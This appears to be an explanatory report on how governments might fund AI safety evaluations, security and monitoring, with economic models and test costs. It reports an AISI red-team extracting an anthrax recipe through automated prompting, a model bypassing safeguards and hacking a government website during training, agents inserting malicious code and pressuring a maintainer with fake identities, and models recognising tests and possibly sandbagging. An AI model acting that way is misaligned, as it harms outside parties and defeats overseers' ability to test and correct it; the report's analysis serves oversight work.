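# Public funding priorities among AI safety measures: evaluations, security and monitoring

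## What evaluations, security and monitoring are, and who pays for them now

Public funding of AI safety is the money governments spend to make advanced AI less likely to cause serious harm. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make the most capable models. Governments worry about harms such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, help with biological weapons, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) acting outside their instructions. Public budgets for this work are small compared with what the industry spends on building AI, and they have to cover measures that work in quite different ways, including evaluations, security hardening and monitoring.

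### What each measure acts on

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, before or after its release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the government, runs many of them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, from May 2026, describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused the direct request. The team then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. AISI passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the fault and report back.

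An evaluation produces knowledge, so the anthrax test did not itself make the chatbot any less dangerous. The danger falls only if the company acts on the result, and AISI has no regulatory power to make it act.

Security hardening covers the measures that stop anyone from stealing, altering or misusing a model's weights, its code or the systems that train it. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up the model, and a thief with a copy can run it without the developer's safeguards. Hardening works by blocking access, for instance by letting fewer people and programs reach the weights or by disconnecting the training machines from the internet. It also has to stop the model itself from breaking into outside systems. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes a case that emerged in September 2026, in which an OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during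 training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. A training environment with no usable route to outside machines would prevent that kind of intrusion even if nobody had tested whether the model tended to attempt it.

Monitoring means watching models and their users in operation to detect and stop harmful conduct. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported that during a routine AISI test, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. AISI had neither sanctioned nor expected this behaviour. A score for how well the agents did their task would not have revealed it; someone had to look at what the agents had done. In commercial use, the equivalent is a company checking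 its logs for an account that keeps asking for attack tools, or an agent that has strayed from its task, and cutting it off.

In practice, the measures depend on one another. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to limit what AI agents can access, monitor their activity and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). The first of these is security hardening and the second is monitoring. Monitoring depends on the ability to shut an agent down, because an alert can't prevent damage unless someone can act on it.

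Who does the monitoring matters for a public budget. A developer can watch its own systems directly, because the prompts, outputs and agents' actions pass through its machines. A government usually cannot, so it depends on incident reporting, a duty to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, and on investigators who follow up. The annual report of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) describes a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would raise incident reporting requirements for essential services and their key suppliers. Those duties would fall on organisations that an attack might hit, not on AI developers as such. Public monitoring tends to come later than a company's own, often after the harm has begun, but an authority that receives reports from many organisations can spot a pattern that none of them would see alone.

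### Five economic terms and a smoke alarm

Choosing between these measures takes a little economics, and a block of flats is enough to explain the terms.

An owner deciding whether to buy a smoke alarm will think mostly of his own flat, even though a fire there could spread to the neighbours. The neighbours' loss would be an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. If the local council tests twenty brands of alarm and publishes the names of those that fail, the list is a *public good*, because every household can use it at once and the council cannot easily keep it from people who paid nothing towards it. The first alarm in a flat adds a lot of safety, but the fourth adds hardly any. The *marginal return* is the benefit of the next alarm, which can be far below the average benefit of those already installed.

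Now the council gives away 100 alarms, and 70 of them go to households that were about to buy one anyway. Only the other 30 households are safer than they would have been. The share of publicly funded work that would not have happened without the public money is called *additionality*, and here it is 30 per cent. The 70 households keep the money they would have spent, and this replacement of private spending by public spending is called *crowding out*.

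All five carry over to AI. A developer whose model helps someone attack a hospital bears only part of the damage, which is one reason to expect companies to spend too little on safety. A test result works like the council's list only if it is published, and The New York Times notes that AISI keeps a lot of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. There are good reasons for secrecy when the finding is a working method for extracting an anthrax recipe, but it means fewer people benefit. The problem of the 70 households is sharpest for security hardening, because a company has its own motive to stop thieves from copying its most valuable product.

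Public money can also draw private money in. In October 2025 DSIT claimed, in *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, that each £1 of public money for research and development brings in a further £2 of private investment on average. This figure covers all British public research, from cancer medicines to quantum computers, and doesn't show how much private investment an extra £1 would bring in. It is also hard to see why the ratio should apply to AI safety, where much of the private money would have to come from the companies being tested.

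### The British money

Funding for the AI Security Institute (AISI) is the largest public budget line that clearly belongs to one of the three measures. The institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. DSIT allocated it £240 million for the Spending Review period that ends in 2029/30. That is £60 million a year over the four years from 2026/27, close enough to the institute's own figure for ranking. DSIT says the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by mid-2026. AISI developed within DSIT and is now part of the Cabinet Office.

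The government added to this in its Budget of 28 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) had outlined the main measures four days earlier. The trade magazine Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also reports plans for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

| Line in the October 2026 package | Sum | Purpose | Nearest measure |
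|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, additional money | £120m | Testing new systems, research, technical standards | Evaluation |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Investigating and responding to rogue-agent incidents | Public monitoring |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £100m for an AI Biosecurity Lab that detects and tracks biological threats; £65m for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | None of the three |
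| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents for national cyber defence, including a £25m challenge fund for British firms | None of the three |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Finding weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy | None of the three |

techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade association, counts more than £415 million for AI security within an AI package of more than £700 million. The £415 million is the sum of the table without the Agentic Security Unit. Professional Security also lists £154 million for strengthening cyber defences, which may well overlap with the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre, so adding it on top would risk counting the same money twice.

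With the unit included, the table comes to £455 million. Nearly two-thirds of that, £295 million, pays for defending the country against what AI might help people do, through pathogen surveillance, medical countermeasures and patched infrastructure. These are sensible purchases that would also help against attackers who don't use AI, but they don't change the models themselves. About a quarter of the total goes to AISI and about a tenth to the new unit for rogue agents. None of the lines is for protecting model weights, though some of AISI's money may help protect them indirectly, since part of its job is to help companies improve their security. It would therefore be a serious mistake to read "£415 million for AI security" as money for security hardening in the sense used here.

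HM Treasury announced the extra £120 million as a single sum without saying how many years it covers, so it cannot be added directly to the institute's annual £66 million. Spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, it would add £40 million a year and raise the institute's budget by about 60 per cent. A longer or shorter period would change that increase considerably. The £120 million is separate from the £360 million of government backing that The New York Times reported in May, five months before the Budget.

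### What the companies put in

Companies already contribute to some of these public programmes. The clearest example is the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI leads. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It is separate from evaluations, security and monitoring, but could improve all three. The fund offers grants of up to £1 million, plus up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. In February 2026 it reached £27 million and made its first awards, to 60 projects in 8 countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are also backers, alongside charities and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, but DSIT gives no separate sums for them.

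How much OpenAI's £5.6 million adds to alignment research depends on what the company would otherwise have done with the money. Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research, described the contribution as a complement to OpenAI's internal alignment work. If the money came out of that internal work, the gain is smaller than £5.6 million, though moving research to independent teams may have some value in itself.

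Support for the new Biosecurity Lab includes up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The lab can use these credits only to run the companies' models. Supplying the computing may cost the companies much less than the credits' face value. Treating the £200 million as cash would make the companies look like larger funders of the initiative than the government, whose share is £165 million.

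None of this measures what developers spend on safety in-house. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have teams working on safety controls, and such companies presumably carry out and pay for a large part of the world's security hardening and monitoring of AI models. The amounts they give to British public programmes don't show how much they spend in-house. A funder who wants to claim additionality needs the in-house figures for each measure separately, since a company may spend a lot on evaluations and little on securing its model weights.

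### The American money

The United States, home to most of the leading developers, spends far less than Britain on its testing body. According to text quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress's agreement for the 2026 fiscal year provides at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and "up to" $10 million through its AI center. AISI's £66 million is worth about $88 million at mid-2026 exchange rates, and the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American figure at about one-eighth of the British one.

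The center, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has problems besides funding. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and, according to two former officials, had been told to report informally to a White House office. In June, the House science committee approved a bill that would establish the center in law and authorize funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Even if the bill becomes law, Congress will still have to appropriate the money.

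### The next pound or dollar

The American center may have the stronger claim to the next dollar because its budget is smaller. By the usual argument from marginal returns, a body with $10 million has probably left useful tests undone that a body with $88 million has already run. But a center that has stopped publishing turns extra money into a public good less readily than one that publishes. The British institute may be limited by hiring instead. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, so there may be a limit to how many more such people another £10 million can attract.

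Instead of evaluation, the same £10 million could pay for better protection of a developer's weights, for investigators and a reporting system for AI incidents, or for private firms that check AI systems on behalf of others. The government has a plan for such firms, but techUK points out that the plan has no dedicated funding line. Governments cannot choose between these options from past budgets, which record what was bought but not how much harm it prevented. They need to decide where the next public pound or dollar would lower the risk from AI the most, not counting any reduction that companies would have paid for themselves.

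## Putting a money value on a reduction in AI risk

To find where extra public spending would reduce AI risk the most, a government has to put a money value on the reduction so that it can compare it with the cost. Economists usually do this in one of two ways. Cost-benefit analysis estimates what a programme achieves, puts a price on the result and compares that with the cost. Break-even analysis starts from the cost and works out how much the programme would have to achieve to be worth it. Cost-benefit analysis has produced the larger figures for AI, some above a tenth of national income a year. Break-even analysis is probably the better guide for a programme the size of Britain's AI Security Institute, because it doesn't have to start with an estimate of effectiveness.

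### The price of a statistical life

Cost-benefit analysis of a programme that prevents deaths requires a money value for each death prevented. Governments use the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay for small changes in their risk of dying. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

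American agencies routinely value preventing a death at about $10 million or more, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. The paper, by Stanford economist Charles Jones, applies this figure to the chance that AI kills everyone. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's average GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). This would be a one-off payment to protect all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimates that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate. That estimate is a ceiling because it assumes the spending would certainly remove the entire risk.

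Jones uses Covid-19 to argue that sums like this are less strange than they look. The pandemic killed 1.3 million people in the United States, and its mortality rate was around 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting back their economic activity, which cost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar effort might be worthwhile. Jones doesn't put much weight on the comparison, noting that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. A more important difference for a public budget is that staying at home affected infection fairly directly, whereas no purchase affects the risk of an AI catastrophe as directly.

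### Jones's model

The model has one representative person, who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The danger arrives once, at the end of a period of several years, and either kills everyone or doesn't. Spending more on reducing the risk means consuming less now but having a better chance of living out the rest of one's life. The best amount to spend is the point where the consumption given up for the last dollar is worth as much as the expected life that dollar adds.

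Risk falls as spending rises, with diminishing returns. Jones's curve can be written as

risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^G]

where δ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, G is total spending measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline δ is 1%, and both φ and ξ are one-half. Spending a full year's GDP then takes the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's worth takes it to 0.625%, and no amount takes it below 0.5%.

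| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10m | $5m–$15m |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Weight given to future generations | None | None |

Whether to spend anything depends on a simple condition. Spending is worthwhile only if

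effectiveness × years × willingness to pay > 1

Effectiveness is the 0.5 just described, and the baseline period is 10 years. To estimate willingness to pay, Jones starts with a life worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average American consumption at $56,000 a year. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones reduces the value to $7.5 million. Discounting at about 1% a year brings it to roughly 120 years of consumption. A 1% chance of losing that is worth 1.2 years of consumption, and because spending can remove only half the risk, willingness to pay is 0.6. The condition becomes 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1.

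If spending were a fifth as effective, or if money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the product would fall to 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The best amount would also be zero with a starting risk of 0.1%, which gives a product of 0.3.

At the baseline, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Halving the initial risk to 0.5%, roughly the Covid level, lowers it to 8.3%, and assuming that only 20% of the risk is removable lowers it to 5.9%. Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which solves the model repeatedly with assumptions drawn at random from the ranges in the table. He did this 10 million times for each of three cases: the selfish baseline, one that adds a future generation the size of today's population, and one that lets the initial risk go as high as 10%.

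| Case | Average best spending, share of GDP per year | Runs where the best spending is zero | Runs where it is at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish baseline | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation added | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Initial risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

In the selfish case, fewer than 2% of the runs give spending between zero and 1% of GDP. Spending is nearly always either zero or large, so the average of 8.1% does not represent a typical run. The spread also reflects the ranges Jones picked. He gave every value within each range the same weight, so an effectiveness of 0.9 is treated as just as likely as 0.1. That is a reasonable way to show what the result depends on, but the 65.1% is not a measured probability that large spending is justified.

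### Do the baseline numbers add up?

There seems to be a problem with how the model uses the ten years. At the baseline, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. That spending costs $85,000 per person, and the purchase would lose money even if the cost were only the $56,000 that the average American consumes. Diminishing returns make the first dollars the best ones, but on these figures they return only about 40 cents each, measured against GDP.

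The model's recommended spending has the same problem. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP. Jones values eliminating *all* the removable risk at 0.6 years of GDP, so the recommended spending is more than twice the value of the entire benefit and would achieve only two-thirds of it.

The likely cause is that the calculation counts ten years of spending towards the reduction in risk but only one year of lost consumption as the cost. If both sides covered the same number of years, the years would cancel, and spending would be justified only if effectiveness × willingness to pay exceeded 1. At the baseline the product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best level of spending would be zero. The share of simulations that end at zero would rise well above a third, since the threshold in every run would be 5 to 20 times higher.

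These figures come from the March 2025 version. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios considered. Funders should work through the units before citing the 8.1% or the 15.8%.

AI safety spending could still be worth the money. Jones's effectiveness figure is a guess about spending on the scale of the whole American economy, and the curve applies the same guess to the first $100 million. That money could go to a handful of unusually useful projects and do far more per dollar. The correction also leaves the $100,000 valuation unchanged, because that valuation doesn't depend on the model. But it shows that a high value of life isn't enough to justify the spending. Even with the risk at 1% and a life valued at $10 million, the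 case for spending depends on how much it reduces the risk.

### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis leaves that quantity open and solves for it. The expected loss from a hazard is its probability multiplied by its cost. A programme that lowers the expected loss by some percentage brings a benefit equal to that percentage of the loss, and it pays for itself when the benefit at least equals its cost:

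risk reduction × expected loss ≥ cost

Dividing both sides by the expected loss gives the smallest reduction that will do:

break-even reduction = cost / expected loss

Suppose a programme costs $100 million a year, slightly more than the AI Security Institute's current annual funding, and addresses an AI hazard with a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is 2% of $1 trillion, or $20 billion a year. To break even, the programme has to reduce that expected loss by $100 million, or 0.5%. It could do so by lowering the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1.99%, or by reducing the loss from a disaster by 0.5%.

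The 2% and the $1 trillion are illustrative figures, not forecasts. The important result is how the answer changes when these figures change.

| Yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss | Expected loss per year | Break-even reduction for a $100m programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20bn | 0.5% |
| 0.2% | $2bn | 5% |
| 0.02% | $200m | 50% |
| 0.01% | $100m | 100% |

If the yearly risk is 0.2%, the programme has to remove a twentieth of it to cover its cost, which is demanding but not absurd. At 0.01%, it would have to eliminate the risk entirely, and below that it can't cover its cost however well it works.

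If a year's spending lowers the risk for several years, the formula's denominator should include the expected losses of all those years, with later years discounted. If the programme also brings benefits besides the avoided losses, such as tools that companies can use to make ordinary products more reliable, the numerator should be the cost minus the value of those benefits.

A low break-even figure is easy to misuse, though. If 340 million Americans face Jones's 1% risk of extinction and each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $34 trillion, or $3.4 trillion a year over a decade. A $100 million programme breaks even against that annual loss if it removes 0.003% of the risk. Supporters of almost any programme could claim that much, so the test stops separating good programmes from useless ones.

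Such a claim is also impossible to check against outcomes. Cutting the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1.99% would prevent an average of one disaster in 10,000 years, which nobody could detect from experience. Evidence has to come from intermediate results, such as how many dangerous faults a test finds and a developer then repairs, how much longer a thief needs to reach the weights, and how many harmful accounts a monitor catches. Converting those results into a percentage of expected loss takes judgement, and most of the disagreement about a programme is likely to be about that conversion.

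### RAND's studies

The American research organisation RAND has applied this approach to AI policy in two studies. Brian Jackson and David Frelinger's *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025) covers hazards from industrial accidents to human extinction. According to a listing on RAND's *September 11 2001 terrorist attacks* page that appears to describe this report, it examines "what must be true" for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs.

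Jackson and Frelinger used cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters as analogies to build plausible AI scenarios, with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more (Jackson 2026, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*). Even the largest of these fall well short of a national or global catastrophe. Jackson argues that enough such incidents could still add up to a very large sum and reduce the benefits of adopting AI.

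This range matters as much to a funder as the headline disaster. Suppose a country expects ten AI incidents a year at $5 million each. The expected loss is $50 million, so a $100 million programme aimed only at those incidents cannot break even. If the country instead expects one $1 billion incident a year, the same programme breaks even by preventing a tenth of the damage. Break-even figures for frequent, moderate incidents can also be checked, at least roughly, because a country with many incidents a year can see whether their number or cost is falling.

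*Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026), a later RAND study, examines a $10 billion American investment. A one-sentence summary on the discussion site Society Speaks, under the Dutch title *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), describes it as a break-even analysis of whether such an investment "could be justified" across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. A positive answer would mean that the investment pays off under some plausible set of assumptions, which is weaker than showing that it will pay off.

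A $10 billion programme would be about three times what the federal government put into all non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. That figure was roughly $3.3 billion, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

At the illustrative hazard of $20 billion a year, spending $10 billion must reduce the risk by 50% to break even if its effects last one year. If they last ten years, the expected loss over the period is about $200 billion before discounting, and a 5% reduction is enough. The lifetime of a research programme's results can therefore matter as much as the size of the risk. A method for making models more reliable might stay useful for a decade, or a new kind of model might make it obsolete in eighteen months, in which case the programme would have to remove a third of the risk to break even.

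### Invented probabilities, future people and cheaper lives

The most common complaint about all these calculations is that the probabilities are made up, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a 1% or 2% chance. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The survey shows that concern is widespread among people who know the technology, but their opinions aren't measurements, and experts can share the same mistake.

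Break-even analysis answers part of the complaint, because it can also solve for the probability. Suppose a funder believes that a $100 million programme would cut the risk of the $1 trillion loss by 1%. The programme then breaks even if the yearly chance of the loss is $100 million / (1% × $1 trillion), or 1%. Advisers who put the chance at 2% and 10% should both vote for the programme, and one who puts it at 0.1% should vote against it. The advisers then only have to agree on whether the chance is above or below 1%, which is easier than agreeing on a number. This doesn't help when the plausible range includes values on both sides of 1%, and a government then needs a way to decide without agreed probabilities.

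A government that refuses to estimate a hazard's probability and spends nothing on it still acts as though the probability were below the threshold that would justify spending, but without showing any calculation.

There is also disagreement about whether to count people who don't exist yet. Extinction would prevent all future generations from living, and some philosophers think this loss is far greater than the deaths of those now alive. Others deny that possible people have any claim on a public budget. Jones sets their value to zero in his baseline so that his case doesn't depend on them. When he does include them, he cautiously adds only one generation, equal in size to the present population, and values each member at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples what is at stake and, with his other baseline assumptions unchanged, raises optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to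 29.5%.

The value placed on future people often doesn't affect the choice between safety measures. If two programmes both lower the chance of extinction, tripling the value of avoiding extinction triples both benefits and leaves their order unchanged. The order can change when one programme mainly prevents extinction and the other mainly prevents fraud or hospital outages. A high weight on future people then favours the first, even if it is far less certain to work. Public bodies that rank programmes of both kinds should state the weight they used.

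A programme can pass a cost-benefit test at $10 million a life and still be a poor use of money if a vaccination campaign or safer road junctions would save a life for $1 million. The test only compares the programme with leaving the money with taxpayers, not with the other things a government could buy.

The remedy is to require AI programmes to return as much per dollar as the best alternative use of the money. If that alternative returns $5 of benefit for each $1 spent, the break-even reduction in the $20 billion example rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. AI programmes might meet this standard, partly because a $1 trillion loss includes much besides deaths, and partly because governments have spent so little on them that good projects may remain unfunded. But that has to be shown for each programme. In a particular budget round, money saved on AI safety often wouldn't go to vaccines, but that is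 a weak reason to spend it badly.

### A large total and the choice of measure

Suppose that all the objections fail and that Jones's conclusion is right after all. A forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, shows where this leads. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so the title claims that spending is less than a thousandth of what it should be. The post reads Jones's range of 1–8% of GDP as $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States alone. (The upper figure is too low on the post's own arithmetic: if 1% is $290 billion, 8% is about $2.3 trillion.)

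Jones's model gives very little guidance on how to divide a budget among safety measures, because it uses a single number for the effectiveness of all spending, whether on evaluations, security or monitoring. If evaluations were twice as effective as that number implies and security half as effective, the average, and therefore the total spending the model justifies, could stay the same, but the best allocation would be very different.

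Suppose two programmes each cost $100 million a year and act on the $20 billion hazard. One lowers the expected loss by 1%, which is worth $200 million, and the other lowers it by 5%, which is worth $1 billion. Assessed separately, both pass a break-even test because they exceed the 0.5% threshold, but the test doesn't show that a funder who can afford only one should choose the second.

It may also be wrong to add the two benefits together. If both programmes catch the same misuse, funding both brings less than $1.2 billion in benefits. This would happen if a test led a developer to block a dangerous request that a monitor would also have caught. Other programmes, such as monitoring and shutdown controls, only work together, and a total for the whole field doesn't show these overlaps or dependencies.

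People can take the danger seriously without agreeing on remedies. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports a study in which 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds in January and February 2025. They had limited optimism that most of the options were feasible or desirable, and they grew more sceptical over the rounds. The study covered legal and policy measures, so it doesn't show how well evaluations or monitoring work.

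Jones ends his paper by asking which policies should address the externalities of AI development. In a 2026 interview article from Stanford GSB, his business school, he suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to pay for safety research. Deciding how to spend the revenue would still require breaking the single effectiveness number into a cost and a risk reduction for each measure, at the scale of the available budget.

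## What evaluations cost and how they reduce risk

Running an existing test on one AI model usually costs between a few dollars and about $10,000, which is tiny compared with the $100 million programmes in the break-even examples. Designing tests that find real dangers and getting someone to act on the results are much harder. That work probably takes up most of a public budget for evaluations and accounts for most of the doubt about what the money achieves.

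### What a test costs

To evaluate an AI agent, a tester needs a way to grade the answers, a set of tasks and enough computing power for the agent to attempt them. Comparing the agent with people means paying experts to try the same tasks. Tests of dangerous skills also need secure access to the model and somewhere safe to run it, and all of this takes staff.

Computing has the best published figures. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from a platform where developers share models and data, gives these prices:

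| Test | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing 50 software faults | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | 165 tasks for a general assistant | $7.80–$2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Seven research-engineering tasks of up to 8 hours | $140–$840 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 |

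These tests measure useful skills rather than dangerous ones, but an agent attempting a cyberattack in a test uses computing power in much the same way.

Costs vary widely because model prices differ, as does the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, to estimate that testing one agent on a selection of the leaderboard's benchmarks had a median cost of about $800, and that 242 runs cost about $46,000. Such figures can be very inaccurate. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) compared the leaderboard's costs with standardised estimates based on the amount of text the agents processed, and found that the two differed by a factor of up to 11.7.

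Evaluations cost more when the tasks are hard. In *AutoformBench* (2026), nine models tried to translate advanced mathematics into code that a computer can check, and their 3,069 attempts cost $125,606. Failed attempts accounted for 61.8% of that total, averaging about $57 each, compared with $28 for successful ones. In a safety test, money spent on failed attempts would not be wasted, because testers hope to see attacks fail. But a failure is reassuring only if the agent had enough time and money to succeed.

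Repeating a test multiplies its cost. If an agent can complete a dangerous task in 10% of its attempts, a single run will miss this 90% of the time, and eight runs will miss it 43% of the time. It takes 29 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Hugging Face estimates that running everything on the leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to $320,000. Developers also retest their products as they build them. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass over a larger software benchmark at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model, and a development cycle can involve dozens of passes.

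Comparing AI agents with human experts can cost far more than the computing needed to run the agents. RE-Bench comes from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, and its human baseline consists of 71 attempts by experts. If each attempt lasted the full eight hours and experts were paid a hypothetical $150 an hour, the baseline would cost about $85,000, a hundred times as much as the most expensive single pass by an AI agent.

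Grading is expensive too. PaperBench has 8,316 grading criteria, which would take nearly 1,400 hours to write at ten minutes each. Applying them costs $66 a paper with a cheap AI model and about $830 with a more expensive one. At the higher price, grading would cost twice as much as the attempts.

Staff cost even more. Paying 100 technical staff at Britain's AISI the maximum of £145,000 each would take £14.5 million of the £60 million a year that DSIT (2025) planned for the institute. All 242 of Ndzomga's runs would cost less than 0.1% of that £60 million. Hugging Face argues that AI safety institutes now run out of money before they run out of technical ability. That is plausible for a university group, but benchmark runs seem unlikely to strain AISI's budget.

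### From a test result to a lower risk

Since a test lowers risk only if someone acts on the result, the size of the reduction can be written as

risk reduction = share of expected loss from testable faults × chance the test finds the fault × chance someone acts × share of the loss the action removes

Testable faults are those that a test of the model could reveal, such as a willingness to help with an attack. A badly protected server from which a thief could copy the weights isn't one of them. Suppose testable faults account for 10% of the expected loss and each of the other quantities is 50%. Then

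10% × 50% × 50% × 50% = 1.25%

All four numbers are invented. A 1.25% reduction in the illustrative $20 billion hazard is worth $250 million a year, so a $100 million testing programme would pay for itself. The programme would lose money if the three 50% figures were each below about 37%, because the reduction would then be less than the 0.5% needed to break even.

Multiplying averages can mislead, though, because the faults that are easiest to find may also be the hardest to ignore. For example, half of the testable loss might come from conspicuous faults, which testers find 90% of the time and companies act on 90% of the time once they are found. The other half might come from hidden faults, for which both rates are 10%. The averages are still 50%, but the chance of finding a fault and acting on it is 41% instead of 25%, and the overall reduction rises to about 2%. If hidden faults cause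 90% of the testable loss, the reduction falls to 0.45% and the programme no longer breaks even. So a funder needs to know whether the tests find the faults that cause the most loss, which a count of faults found doesn't show.

### Faults that tests miss

The chance that an evaluation finds a fault may be falling. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass that test and still be dangerous.

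Test awareness is already a problem with OpenAI's most capable models. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found signs that GPT-6 Astra knew it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. In the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI acknowledged that this awareness limits what its alignment tests show. In the card for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reports even more signs of awareness, according to extracts the blogger thezvi published in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

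If a test finds half of the faults when the model doesn't recognise it and none when it does, recognition in 41.1% of cases lowers the chance of finding a fault from 50% to 29%. By the formula, the overall reduction in risk then falls from 1.25% to 0.74%. This rough estimate is too pessimistic if models recognise some tests but behave as usual, which they may do. But the true recognition rate could be higher than 41.1%, because testers can only count the cases they detect.

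OpenAI's biological tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but one outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, and another, SecureBio, found mixed results. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some of the tests and underperformed, deliberately or not. Differences in tasks and grading could also explain the results, and an official reading them would have trouble telling which explanation was right.

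Tests also become less informative as models improve, because once a model can complete almost every task in a test, the test can't distinguish it from a stronger one. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Measuring longer horizons would require tasks that take an expert several days, and experts willing to do them, so human baselines cost more as models improve.

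OpenAI's scale for cyber risk has a similar ceiling. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explained that a model reaches the top level, Critical, if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. GPT-6 Astra and its successor have both reached Critical, so the level alone can't show how much more dangerous the newer model is.
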